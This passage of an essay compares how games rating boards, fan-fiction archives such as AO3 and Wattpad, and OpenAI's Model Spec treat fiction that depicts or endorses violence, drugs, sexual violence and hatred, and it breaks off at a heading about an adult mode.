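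*Undertale* (2015) is a harder test because it rewards cruelty in order to criticise it. It looks like an ordinary role-playing game. Killing monsters earns the player EXP, and enough EXP raises her LOVE and makes her stronger, though she can spare every monster she meets. Players who know the genre will assume that EXP means experience points and LOVE means level. Near the end, a skeleton named Sans explains that they stand for "execution points" and "level of violence".

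In its first few hours, *Undertale* rewards the player for killing, but it also rewards a player who kills nobody with its happiest ending. The early rewards tempt the player to kill, much as Humbert's eloquence in *Lolita* tempts the reader to sympathize with him. A reviewer who listed only those rewards would get the game's stance backwards. Rewards are a fairly good guide to this game's stance if the reviewer counts all of them, which means finishing the game more than once.

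### Labels that leave stance out

Rating boards describe their most serious material in quite different terms. The ESRB wording below comes from its *Ratings Guide*, and the PEGI wording comes from the account of its adults-only label in *PEGI Ratings*, a British guide for parents from Ask About Games. The Australian wording comes from the grounds for refusing a game in the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Computer Games 2023*. The German wording comes from section 131 of the country's criminal code, which limits what the USK can approve.

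| | Violence | Crime | Drugs | Sexual violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | "Graphic and realistic-looking depictions of physical conflict" (intensity) | No category | "The consumption or use of illegal drugs" (subject) | "Depictions of rape or other violent sexual acts" (subject) |
| PEGI 18, in Ask About Games | "torture and the infliction of severe pain and injury" (intensity) | "detailed descriptions of criminal techniques" (level of detail) | "the glamorisation and promotion of illegal drug use" (stance) | "Sexual violence and sexual threats" (subject) |
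| Refusal, in the guidelines of the Australian Government | "violence with a very high degree of impact" (intensity) | "Detailed instruction or promotion" (level of detail, stance) | "Material promoting or encouraging proscribed drug use" (stance) | "Implied sexual violence related to incentives and rewards" (subject, reward) |
| Germany, section 131 | Cruel violence, if the work "glorifies or trivialises" it (stance) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only as cruel violence |

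ESRB's descriptors don't mention whether a game endorses what it depicts. The difference between its Mature rating, for players 17 and over, and its Adults Only rating is partly the length of violent scenes, since Adults Only games may include "prolonged scenes of intense violence". A war game that makes killing look glorious and one that makes it look disgusting can therefore carry the same label. ESRB chose this approach deliberately. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its research before the launch found that parents wanted impartial information about content. A parent who wants to keep a nine-year-old from seeing dismemberment probably doesn't care much whether the game presents it as wrong.

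Context does influence the people who choose the label. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, publishers of boxed games must fill in a questionnaire about content, context, reward systems and player control, and submit a video that includes the most extreme scenes. In *Part 6* of an official history of the board (Harris 2020), ESRB's Rocco Buffalino explains that raters want to see the build-up to decapitations, not just a montage of them, "so we know why those heads are being cut off". His colleague Bill Garrity adds that a game may differ from an earlier one with similar content because it is more voyeuristic. Gaut made the same point with his example of the prying novel.

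### What PEGI means by glamorising

According to Ask About Games' *Content descriptors*, PEGI can give a game that depicts illegal drug use an age rating of 16, but it gives one that glamorises drug use an 18.

In its 2007 questionnaire for publishers, printed in the *Handbook for Coders & Contacts* (2008), PEGI defined glamorising drugs as showing that a character who takes them can succeed afterwards, for example "win the game, get the girl, kill the enemy, commit the crime". The definition covered only real, illegal drugs. A game glamorised crime, which meant a 16 rating, if it could encourage the player to think that "crime pays" or has no bad consequences.

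These definitions replace a question about stance with one about plot, which a publisher can answer with a yes or no, but they produce some odd results. A detective who takes cocaine, solves the case and then loses his family and his job has succeeded after using drugs, so a publisher who read the definition literally would have to tick the box. A publisher might not have to tick it for a game full of beautiful, witty heroin addicts who never achieve anything. The test for crime has a similar weakness, since the novel with the landlady would still portray its narrator's actions as wrong even if the police never charged him.

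PEGI's adult category still covers the glamorisation of illegal drug use, according to its *What do the labels mean?* page. It also covers gross violence, "apparently motiveless killing" and violence towards defenceless characters. PEGI's current public descriptions don't mention glamorised crime, although Ask About Games notes that games rated 16 "will not necessarily show any negative consequences to crime". PEGI also gives an 18 to games with stereotypes that are likely to encourage hatred, which depends more on a game's probable effect than on what it endorses.

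PEGI has had more trouble with gambling than with drugs. In 2020 it decided that any new game that teaches or encourages gambling must receive an 18. Under this rule it gave an 18 to *Balatro* (2024), in which the player scores points by making poker hands and collects jokers that change the rules, but never bets any money. GamesMarket's *PEGI Reviews Classification Criteria Following Successful Balatro Appeal* reports that Germany's USK had rated it 12.

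*Balatro*'s publisher appealed, and in February 2025 PEGI's Complaints Board lowered the rating to 12. The board accepted that the game explains poker hands but found that the game had "mitigating fantastical elements", according to Game Developer, a trade publication. It also lowered the rating of *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game built around a slot machine, from 18 to 12. Insider Gaming's *Balatro, Luck Be A Landlord Win PEGI Ratings Appeals* quotes the board's further reason, that the game taught "no specific transferable gambling skills". Neither reason depends on whether the games approve of gambling. The board considered context in the first case and, in the second, whether a player could apply anything learned from the game in a real casino. Both original ratings came from the same subject-based rule.

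### Rewards under Australian law

Australia's guidelines classify games by impact, on a scale from very mild to very high. A scene can have more impact if it is long, detailed or realistic, or if the player controls it or gains something from it. Context can justify material that would otherwise be too strong for a category, and the law behind the guidelines requires the classification board to consider artistic merit.

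Several terms in the guidelines also refer to whether a game endorses what it depicts. One guiding principle is to take account of community concern about depictions that "condone or incite violence", particularly sexual violence. The board must refuse a game that promotes crime, violence, paedophile activity or illegal drug use. The guidelines don't define "promotion", and under them undefined words take their ordinary dictionary meaning. They also ban instruction in several of the same activities, whatever the game's stance.

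The rule on drugs and rewards has caused the most disputes. The board must refuse any game that links illegal drug use to incentives or rewards, even if only adults could buy it. In May 2018 it applied this rule to *We Happy Few*, which is set in a 1960s English town where people take a drug called Joy to forget what they did during the war, and attack anyone who seems unhappy. The game presents the town as a nightmare and Joy as a large part of the problem, but a player who takes Joy can walk past the townspeople without trouble. *We Happy Few was refused classification due to drug use* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that the board considered the drug an incentive or reward because it made progress easier. The publisher asked for a review, and in July the separate Classification Review Board overturned the refusal and rated the game R 18+, the adults-only category.

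Stevenson thought the original decision followed the guidelines, and it probably did. But a satire about a drug has to show why people take it. If Joy did nothing for players, they would not understand the townspeople, and the game would satirize them less effectively. The board treated evidence of a reward as sufficient, which is the same mistake a reviewer would make by stopping *Undertale* halfway.

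In February 2022, the Australian Classification Board refused *RimWorld*, a game about running a colony on a distant planet, under the same rule. The Review Board again allowed it for adults a few weeks later. Stevenson also recalls that the Classification Board refused *Fallout 3* over its use of morphine and passed it after the makers renamed the drug Med-X, although the new name did not change whether the game endorsed drug use. According to the Classification Board's entry for *Starfield*, that game is restricted to adults because of interactive drug use, while its violence alone would have fitted the category below.

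The guidelines are more lenient about rewards for violence. A reward can increase the impact of a killing, but it isn't in itself a reason to refuse to classify the game. A studio can therefore sell Australian adults a game that rewards the player for each murder, but not one that rewards her for taking heroin.

The strict approach makes most sense for sexual violence. The Australian board must refuse a game that rewards even implied sexual violence. Awarding points for rape gives the player a reason to want the rape to succeed, and it is hard to see why a game criticizing rape would need to award them. Collective Shout made a related complaint in its campaign over Steam and itch.io. A game in which a character survives a rape may still qualify for an adult rating in Australia if the player gains nothing from the rape.

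The guidelines justify being stricter with games than with films on the grounds that players perform the actions themselves, and do so repeatedly. This may give games a higher impact and so more potential for harm, especially to minors. Research on players is needed to establish whether it does.

### Glorifying and trivialising in Germany

Section 131 of Germany's criminal code comes closest to a general rule against endorsing violence. It bans distributing works that depict cruel or inhuman violence against human or human-like beings in a way that glorifies or trivialises it. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and reporting on current or historical events is exempt. German youth protection law prevents the USK from rating a game that breaks section 131 or glorifies war.

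"Trivialises" covers more than endorsement. A comic game in which pedestrians burst like balloons doesn't endorse running people over, but it may make their deaths seem unimportant. Plenty of slapstick does the same, so the term would cover a great many works if the law didn't also require the violence to be cruel or inhuman.

The section also covers works that present cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. In a 1992 case about the horror film *The Evil Dead*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said a work does this above all when it shows cruelty to give the audience sadistic pleasure in it. Gaut's objection to *Juliette* was very similar. The court also held that zombies were not human beings under the section, and the German parliament later added the words about human-like beings.

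In 2004 a Munich court used section 131 to confiscate *Manhunt*, a game in which a man who makes snuff films forces a condemned prisoner to murder gang members on camera. The court found that it presented killing people as fun, and as more fun the more brutally the player did it. The game awards the player stars for brutality at the end of a level. A defender could fairly say that the dialogue praising brutal killings expresses only the views of the film-maker, who is the villain and whom the player eventually kills, but the stars don't belong to any character. The court could therefore point to the scoring as evidence of endorsement, whereas with a novel it would have had to argue about whether the implied author shared the villain's tastes.

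Germany has also moved away from a purely subject-based rule for Nazi symbols in games. German law bans the symbols of Nazi organisations but makes exceptions for purposes such as art and education. Until 2018 the USK would not rate games that showed swastikas, even if the player spent the whole game fighting Nazis. It now considers each game individually.

### Who looks at the game

Raters need to see enough of a game to judge its stance, and the boards differ a good deal in how much they see. ESRB's raters don't play the games. ESRB points out that some games take more than 50 hours and that players can go through them in many different ways. Instead, at least three raters watch a video from the publisher. According to Harris, each rater writes down a rating before the group discusses it, so that nobody simply agrees with the others, and staff then compare the result with earlier decisions.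 After release, testers usually play a boxed game for four or five hours. A tester could easily stop before reaching a scene like the one with Sans, so the raters depend on the publisher to include it in the video.

In Europe, publishers of boxed games also begin with a questionnaire, but the staff who check it for PEGI play the games before issuing a final rating, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026). These staff work at a Dutch institute and Britain's Games Rating Authority. Germany's USK has testers play each game and present it to a panel. GamesMarket's *USK Annual Statistics* reports that the panels reviewed 1,675 games in 2025 and gave about 10% of them an 18 rating.

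Publishers who hide something risk a fine of up to $1 million from ESRB. PEGI's fines range from €5,000 to €500,000, according to Video Games Europe's *All About Games 2025 Key Facts* (2026).

Most new games never reach a rating panel. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the rating bodies set up together, gives the developer of a digital game a single questionnaire and calculates a rating for each region from the answers. GamesMarket reports that 1.3 million USK ratings were issued this way in 2025. Australia accepts these ratings too. The Australian Classification Board's entry for *420 Bird*, a game restricted to adults for "High Impact Drug Use", lists IARC as the applicant. Staff can correct a rating afterwards, but at first the developer selling the game may be the only person who has judged whether it glamorises drugs. Apple and Steam don't take part, and Apple has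 its own ratings.

Developers can reliably say what their game depicts, and nearly as reliably what it rewards. Even honest developers are less reliable on whether it glamorises something, because few people think their own work glamorises anything. PEGI's old definition had faults, but it relied on something a second person could check.

PEGI's largest recent change concerns features that are easy to check. Since June 2026, it has rated new games partly on how they sell things and keep people playing. Video Games Europe lists a default rating of 16 for paid random items, such as loot boxes, and 12 for time-limited offers or for penalising players who don't come back. A game with chat that players can't block or mute receives an 18. These criteria don't depend on what a game depicts or endorses, but "glamorisation of drugs" remains among the grounds for an 18. Better Internet for Kids reports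 that PEGI has also overhauled its gambling criteria since the *Balatro* appeal.

These rules consider rewards for a different reason. A daily login bonus shows what the company wants from its customer, whereas coins for a murder may show how a work treats murder. According to Better Internet for Kids, academics advising on the change saw no hard evidence that loot boxes cause harm or lead to gambling, but PEGI still chose a rating of 16. PEGI (2026) planned to start reclassifying some older games on 1 October 2026. It can identify those with loot boxes, but has no record of which ones pressure players to return.

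## Why do some fan-fiction archives label stories instead of judging them?

The Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a nonprofit site for fan fiction, which is stories that fans write, usually unpaid, about characters from existing books, films and games, or about real celebrities. Volunteers run most of the site, and it holds 18 million works, according to *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026). Authors on AO3 choose the labels for their own stories, whereas a games rating board chooses the label for a boxed game. AO3's reviewers look at a story only if somebody complains about it.

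Amazon allows novels that depict rape without glorifying it, but AO3 also hosts stories that glorify it. AO3's *Content Policy* states, "Unless it violates some other policy, we will not remove Content for offensiveness." AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) confirms that this protects fiction that "contains or promotes offensive and/or oppressive viewpoints". A story must be a fanwork, a term AO3 interprets broadly enough to include original fiction, and it must be legal to post in the United States. AO3's reviewers therefore rarely need to judge whether a story endorses the harm it depicts.

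### How fans came to want such a site

In May 2007, fans were arguing about FanLib, a company that hoped to make money from their unpaid stories. On 17 May, a fan who wrote as Astolat proposed a nonprofit archive instead. *An Archive Of Our Own \o/!* (Coppa, 2026) reprints the proposal, which lists "allowing ANYTHING" among the archive's features, from explicit sex to stories about real people.

Twelve days later LiveJournal, a blogging site where many fan writers posted, suspended about 500 journals. A campaigning group had complained about users who listed interests such as incest and child rape. Staff relied heavily on those lists and suspended Harry Potter fan-fiction groups, a group that discussed *Lolita*, and support groups for survivors of rape. A survivor and an abuser may both list "incest", so staff could not tell from the lists what anyone thought of it. The company apologised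 within days and restored most of the journals.

Fans call the episode Strikethrough because LiveJournal crosses out the names of suspended journals. Stanfill (2024), in *The Platformization of Fandom and its Discontents*, traces the demand for a fan-owned site to this purge and others like it. Astolat had already proposed a new archive before Strikethrough, but the purge probably convinced many people that one was needed.

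AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* describes a pattern in which commercial sites welcome fan fiction while they need users, then later ban some of it. FanFiction.Net, an older commercial site, stopped accepting its most explicit category of stories in 2002 and removed many more adult stories in 2012. AO3 relies on donations instead of advertising, so it doesn't have to satisfy advertisers.

The FAQ also argues that reviewers apply content rules unfairly. They tend to treat a romance between two women as more adult than the same romance between a woman and a man, and so remove it more often. AO3's founders concluded that the safest way to prevent bias was to make as few judgments as possible.

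### One dark story on AO3

Suppose a fan of the novel about the boastful murderer writes her own version. In hers, the landlady admires the killer and keeps quiet, and the victim's mother has no chapter. At the end he strangles the mayor, which the story describes in detail, and he sleeps well afterward. This story endorses murder about as clearly as fiction can.

A writer can't post her story until she chooses at least one option from a list of Archive Warnings. Four of the options are specific: graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and sex involving anyone under 18. She can also select "No Archive Warnings Apply", which would be false for this story, or "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", which is always acceptable and means the story might contain any of the four. She wants the mayor's death to surprise readers, so she picks the last option.

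The writer must also choose a rating. A story with a detailed strangling can't be rated "General" or "Teen", but she can choose "Mature", "Explicit" or "Not Rated", and AO3 won't consider complaints about which of those she picks. She can add her own tags, such as "Villain Wins", but AO3 will never require them, and she doesn't have to say whether the story presents the killer approvingly.

A reader who dislikes gore can exclude "Graphic Depictions of Violence" from his search results, but he will still see this story because its author didn't use that warning. To be safe, he must also exclude every story whose author opted out of warnings, which hides many harmless ones. He can exclude keywords too, but the search covers only titles, summaries, tags and some notes, not the text of the stories. AO3 doesn't keep his exclusions when he starts a new search, unless he has bookmarked the results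 page. If he still comes across the author's work, he can mute her to stop seeing her stories.

Another reader finishes the story and reports it for glorifying murder. A volunteer on AO3's Policy & Abuse committee reviews it, finds no violation and writes to the reader to explain why AO3 allows it. The author never hears about the complaint. Fifty more complaints would slow the committee down but wouldn't change its decision. *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (Parrish, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AO3 repeated its promise to disregard the number of complaints, when users feared that newcomers would try to get stories removed by reporting them in large numbers.

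Complaints like that reader's are common. In June 2025 AO3 said that over 15% of the complaints it receives each year concern material that offends users but breaks no rule. This shows that many users either don't know AO3's policy or don't accept it, though the figure doesn't measure how much of the archive is offensive, since one notorious story can attract many complaints. The committee can close these cases without deciding what a story endorses. Under a rule like Amazon's, its unpaid members would have to read each of these stories to the end and agree on what it endorses.

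A complaint about the label is more likely to succeed. If the author had rated the story "Teen", the committee would ask her to change the rating, and could change it to "Not Rated" itself if she refused. It would not normally remove the story. AO3's *Terms of Service* lets either side appeal to another member of the committee, whose decision is final. Even when a story breaks a more serious rule, the committee usually hides it first and gives the author a deadline to edit it. If the committee deletes the story, it emails her a copy.

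### Labels that need little interpretation

AO3 wrote its warnings so that volunteers could apply them without much literary judgment. "Underage" means under 18 in Earth years, regardless of the law in the author's country or the story's setting. If a character's age is unclear, the committee assumes the character is an adult. If it's unclear whether a character consents to sex or really dies, the author decides which warning fits.

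A fan story modelled on *Lolita* shows why such questions need a default answer. It would need the underage warning or the opt-out. But AO3 requires the rape warning only when a character is clearly unwilling, and a narrator like Humbert tries hard to hide the girl's unwillingness. AO3 leaves the decision about that warning to the author. A volunteer trying to make it would have to see through the narrator, which even Lionel Trilling found difficult.

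The Australian magistrate in Lauren Mastrosa's case took the opposite approach to age, finding that the novel's heroine was in effect a child even though the book gave her age as eighteen. AO3 would have had no reason to investigate, since it permits written sexual scenes about children as long as authors label them. It notes that such fiction is "generally" legal in the United States, where only obscenity law might prohibit it, and tells users elsewhere that they are responsible for obeying their own country's law. A writer in Sydney could follow AO3's labeling rules and still commit a crime by posting such a story.

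Like the ESRB's labels for games, AO3's warnings don't indicate a work's attitude toward what it depicts, so a survivor's account of a rape and a story meant to make rape exciting can carry the same warnings. Programs that researchers train on these warnings have the same limitation.

### What AO3 still removes

AO3 has several more content requirements than the two Macy lists in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE. Macy says the only requirements are that users post fanworks and don't pass off other people's work as their own.

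AO3 bans sexually explicit or suggestive photographs of real children, and images realistic enough to pass for them. It also bars authors from illustrating a story about underage sex with any photorealistic picture of a human being, even an innocent picture of an adult. AO3 admits that many such pictures are harmless, but it wanted a rule that volunteers could apply uniformly "without relying on subjective judgment". It allows drawings. AO3 also bans sex and hate symbols in profile pictures, because readers can't filter those pictures out.

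Harassment is the other main ground for removal, and here the committee does consider context. AO3 allows fiction about real people, even if it is explicit or insulting, and a story in which a celebrity dies horribly is usually acceptable. But using AO3's gift feature to send the same story to the celebrity may be harassment.

AO3 also has a narrow stance-based rule, which bans content that advocates "specific, real, harmful actions towards real people". The rule allows the fan's story about the mayor because the mayor doesn't exist. The pamphlet that printed the murderer's boast under a photograph of a real killer is harder to classify, because praising a past murder isn't clearly a call for a specific act, and "who will be next?" doesn't name a target. If the last line named a person, the committee could remove the pamphlet at once, without a theory of the implied author.

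### FanFiction.Net and Wattpad

FanFiction.Net decides which stories to allow mainly by their level of detail. Its highest permitted rating, M, covers adult themes and suggestive scenes, but the site doesn't accept detailed descriptions of sex or violence, so it may remove a story that its author rated M in good faith. Macy adds that the site has banned whole genres, including scripts and songfics, which are stories built around song lyrics. The strangling scene in the fan's version of the murderer's story would break the rule against detailed violence. The story could stay if she described the strangling briefly, although it would endorse murder just as much.

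Wattpad, a commercial site for original and fan fiction, draws harder distinctions. *Readers Are Freaking Out Thinking Wattpad's Updated Explicit Content Policy* (Parrish, 2026) quotes the guidelines the site rewrote in August 2026. Explicit scenes may involve only characters aged 18 or over, a rule based on subject. Sex must support the story and not be its main purpose. Wattpad also prohibits sexual exploitation, coercion or non-consensual acts "that are glorified", so that part of the rule depends on the story's stance toward those acts.

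Wattpad said that its position on explicit material had not changed. Its earlier notice, *upgrading our moderation capabilities*, already prohibited sexual scenes involving characters under 18, although an author could allude to such an act without describing it. But many writers thought the update banned erotic fiction, and some began moving their stories to AO3.

Keisha D (2026), in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, objects to Wattpad's ban on stories "created primarily for sexual arousal" because nobody can measure that purpose. She expects authors to cut intimate scenes preemptively, and reviewers to judge queer relationships gratuitous more readily than straight ones. Kickstarter abandoned very similar wording after a week of protest. The objection is fair, but Wattpad has a commercial reason for the ban. It sells subscriptions and works with publishers and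 television producers, so, as Parrish points out, it depends on payment companies in a way that AO3 does not. It also has many young users, and it has announced automated tools to detect sexual messages and possible grooming. Labeling stories would not protect real children from that danger.

Some fans want rules stricter than Wattpad's. Macy describes fans who accept wrongdoing in a story only if the plot punishes it, and who don't want an abuser to appear sympathetic even for one chapter. PEGI's old test for glamorised crime was much the same, with the same weakness.

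### The campaign against racism on AO3

The most serious criticism of AO3 came from its own users. In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs AO3, promised to address racism among fans. Many fans thought it had done too little, and from 17 to 31 May 2023 they ran a social-media campaign called End OTW Racism.

Stanfill reports that the campaign cited one author who had written a story full of slurs against Indigenous people specifically to lash out at fans of colour, and others who had used racial slurs against readers who pointed out racism in their stories about ice hockey. The campaigners wanted stronger rules against harassment, including attacks that users organise on other sites. They also wanted a policy against fanworks that people intentionally use to spread hate, but not against works that repeat a racist stereotype by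 accident.

Stanfill argues that AO3 isn't neutral, because choosing not to remove racist stories means choosing to host them, which harms fans of colour. Authors must warn readers about graphic violence, or openly decline to, but they needn't warn anyone about racism. Unhappy fans can't easily leave, because although anyone can copy AO3's software, its readers and stories are harder to move. A security incident that took the site offline from 29 October to 15 November 2026 showed how much readers depend on it. Minkel describes readers sharing huge collections of downloaded stories and setting up copies of the archive, which provoked thousands of takedown requests.

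After the campaign, the OTW published an update on its plans, but AO3 did not ban racist fiction. When it revised its terms in November 2024, AO3 (2024) said it had not changed which works it allowed. In its FAQ, AO3 acknowledges that some stories on the site are bigoted. It says that moderators on other sites often apply rules against racial hatred to the people who complain of racism, and that no large site has solved this problem.

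That reply is partly right, and Stanfill, who sympathises with the campaign, concedes some of it. Someone would have to decide which stories are racist enough to remove. Few white volunteers know enough to do this well, so fans of colour would end up having to read the worst material on the site. But AO3 already trusts its volunteers to weigh context in harassment reports, and bias can affect those decisions too. When an author writes a story to attack particular fans, the evidence is often in the surrounding quarrel, which a reviewer can examine without interpreting the story. AO3 could probably meet much of the campaign's demand by firmly enforcing its harassment policy against such stories.

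A compulsory warning for racism would be less useful than AO3's existing warnings. AO3 says it could not enforce further warnings fairly. Also, an author who writes a racist caricature without noticing won't think to label it, whereas she would know if her hero died.

### Whether warnings work

Labelling is a good alternative to removal only if the labels help readers. Psychologists have tested one kind of label, a warning shown immediately before upsetting material. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined twelve such studies. People who saw a warning were more anxious beforehand, and then found the material about as upsetting as people who saw no warning did. Warnings did not reliably make people avoid the material, and sometimes made them more likely to choose it.

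Some of the experiments used literature. In a study published in 2020, Jones, Bellet and Richard McNally gave passages from novels to 451 trauma survivors and warned some of them before the disturbing passages. They found no sign that the warnings helped, even when a passage matched the reader's own experience. The warnings also seemed to strengthen readers' belief that the trauma was central to who they were. In a 2021 study led by Matthew Kimble, 355 students could read a passage about physical and sexual assault or choose a milder one. More than 96% read the passage about assault.

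These results count against the claim that a warning softens what follows. Wattpad, which encourages authors to add warnings but doesn't require them, makes only the safer claim that warnings can make readers less likely to be surprised.

The results are weaker evidence about AO3's filters. A student in an experiment has agreed to read something and expects to be safe, whereas a reader on AO3 chooses among millions of stories and loses nothing by skipping one. A reader who excludes the rape warning never sees the stories that carry it, so he has no warning to be anxious about. The experiments didn't test this kind of filtering, which may well suit people who already know what they want to avoid, provided that authors label honestly and readers also exclude stories whose authors opted out of using warnings.

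Filters do much less to restrict readers who want the material. AO3 acknowledges that some people search for the same warnings that others exclude, and it doesn't try to stop them. A teenager can open an "Explicit" story by agreeing to see adult content. A reader who admires a murderer in one story can use the tag "Villain Wins" to find more characters like him. Whether that does any harm depends on how such stories affect their readers.

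## What do AI companies' rules say about dark fiction?

An AI company's rules apply before the text exists, whereas publishers, ratings boards and fan-fiction archives judge work that somebody has already made. When a novelist asks ChatGPT for a chapter, the model has to decide from her request whether to write it and how much to show, often with no information about the rest of the book.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published unusually detailed rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and illustrates many rules with sample requests and good and bad replies. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier version, committed OpenAI to letting people create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions".

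The clauses discussed here date from 27 October 2025. OpenAI announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, with the company's most basic commitments unchanged. He focused on the changes he thought important, so he may have left out a reworded clause about fiction.

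### Five kinds of material

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a "root" rule during a conversation. Only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, for instance according to a user's age. The rules below these are defaults, which users or developers who build apps on the model can change. The rule against abuse is a default, so a user can ask the model to insult them.

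| Material | What the rule turns on | Who can relax it in a conversation | Does the exception name art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Subject | Nobody | No |
| Actionable instructions for causing harm | Level of detail, real-world use | Nobody | No |
| Erotica, illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | Subject, level of detail, context | OpenAI | Yes |
| Support for violent extremism | Stance, real-world use | Nobody | No |
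| Hateful content about protected groups | Subject, stance | Nobody | No |

Sexual content involving minors is the only material that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance, fictional or real. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. OpenAI wants the model to refuse but offer a related story without sexual detail, perhaps about the psychological and legal consequences. A writer can therefore get help with a novel about abuse. The model may also discuss abuse in sex education or in someone's account of their own experience, in a factual tone and without graphic description.

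OpenAI's models may not "endorse" or "justify" sexual content involving minors. *Lolita* would probably break this rule, because Humbert spends much of the novel doing both. Nabokov meant good readers to see through him, but the rule makes no allowance for an author's irony. This excludes some serious fiction, but it means the models never have to decide whether a narrator like Humbert is sincere.

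OpenAI's rule on instructions bars detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illegal or could hurt people. It allows no exception for historical or informational purposes and doesn't mention fiction. In OpenAI's example, the model may give a general overview of methamphetamine and its dangers, but no quantities, temperatures or durations. A crime writer loses very little under this rule, because most readers would skip the recipe anyway. Her characters can still cook the drug in a rented trailer, burn their hands and panic when a car pulls up outside.

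### When is a story artistic enough?

OpenAI is more flexible about sex and gore. Its models should not produce erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, or extreme gore, except in "artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate", which include science, history and news. The rule restricts violence only when it is extremely gory, so a model can write about shootings, stabbings and poisonings without relying on the exception.

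OpenAI's artistic exception is narrower than its wording suggests. In the example beneath it, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and in the approved reply the assistant declines to be explicit and writes a non-graphic version. A short story is a work of art by any ordinary definition, so if asking for one were enough to create an artistic context, the approved reply would be explicit. OpenAI must therefore mean something more by "artistic", but the clause doesn't explain what.

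The word "serious" in the *Miller* test is just as vague, but a jury applies it to a whole work, while a model has only the request and perhaps some earlier conversation. A model could reasonably treat a long collaboration on a novel as artistic and a one-line request for a sex scene on a train as something else, although this favours writers who can make their projects sound impressive.

The same exception has to cover rape scenes. Amazon's rule for self-published books depends on whether the book glorifies rape. OpenAI's rule doesn't mention glorification, so a scene that condemns the rapist and a scene that invites readers to enjoy the rape are both judged by whether the context is artistic. A sensible model would probably still treat them differently, but that would depend on how it interpreted the word "appropriate", and two models could interpret it differently.

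### Endorsing extremism and hatred

OpenAI's rule on extremism is the closest it has to a rule about endorsement. The model must not create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", but it may discuss such agendas critically or factually, as in journalism, historical analysis or education.

In one of OpenAI's sample requests, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS. In the reply that OpenAI rejects, the model first describes the group's brutality, adds that it doesn't endorse these views, and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI comments that the content is "disallowed, even with a disclaimer". Gaut and Booth likewise judged a work by how it treats its material and gave little weight to what its author claims. The rule also has a practical reason, since anyone can delete the first paragraph and print the rest.

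In a second example, the user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI approves a reply that quotes one line, identifies it as antisemitic propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. It rejects a reply that quotes the same line and says only that it was a common slogan in the 1930s. Both replies would be acceptable under the use–mention distinction, because they mention the slogan without asserting it, but OpenAI also wants the model to criticize what it quotes.

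Putting criticism beside propaganda is a good rule for answering a question about history, but an awkward one for a novel. Suppose a writer wants a recruiter who talks a lonely boy into joining a terrorist group. The speech has to be persuasive or the boy looks like a fool, and the criticism may not come until his sister buries him 200 pages later. The clause supports two approaches. A model could require criticism beside every piece of propaganda, but it would then have to interrupt the recruiter or make him unconvincing. Or it could consider the novel as a whole and write a persuasive speech, provided the speech would not also work as a recruitment leaflet.

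The rule on hatred has a narrower exception. The model must not generate content that demeans people because of their race, religion, sexual orientation, disability or similar characteristics. It may depict hateful content "from an objective point of view" in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts", without endorsing or legitimizing it. The exception doesn't mention art, although OpenAI's clause on erotica and gore does.

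Because of this omission, a literal reading of the clause excludes a good deal of fiction. A bigot who narrates his own story doesn't have an objective point of view. *Huckleberry Finn* is full of slurs, and its narrator accepts much of the racism around him. A defender of the clause could plausibly answer that a novel exposing a bigot is a critical context, and the Spec does instruct the model to follow the spirit of its rules as well as the letter. Still, a writer comparing the two clauses would have good reason to think OpenAI trusts art more with gore than with racism, and the company could settle the matter by adding one word.

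The examples under the extremism and hate clauses concern pamphlets, classified ads, school taunts and requests for information. None involves fiction, and most of the answers are fairly obvious. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the examples OpenAI added in 2026. He thought they had too many separate reasons for the same answer to teach a model much about difficult cases. A recruiter's speech from a good novel would be a much more useful example.

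None of these clauses rules out the murderer's boast about the mayor's table and the wreath, which contains no gore, no method of killing and no attack on a protected group. OpenAI's models should refuse to produce the pamphlet that reprints the boast in praise of a real killer, because OpenAI separately forbids them to encourage or promote illegal behaviour. That clause doesn't define "promote", so it is less clear whether it covers a story that simply admires its invented killer, like the fan's version on AO3.

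### Editing a chapter that already exists

OpenAI allows its model to translate, summarise or improve the grammar of text that a writer supplies, even when the result contains material the model would not normally produce. The model must not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts, and it may never transform sexual content involving minors. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so a transformed version adds little risk.

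A model following the rule can copy-edit a user's pages of extreme gore, but it can't write another page unless the artistic exception applies. Oddly, a novelist who drafts her own violent scenes can get help with every sentence, while one with the same book in mind who asks the model for a first draft may get a refusal.

A company's written rules are only partial evidence of how its products treat dark fiction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour and can never cover every situation. The Spec also covers only the model, while the product includes separate monitoring and enforcement. A filter could therefore block a scene even when the model complies with the request, and only measurement can show how often filters flag ordinary fiction.

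### The adult mode that didn't arrive

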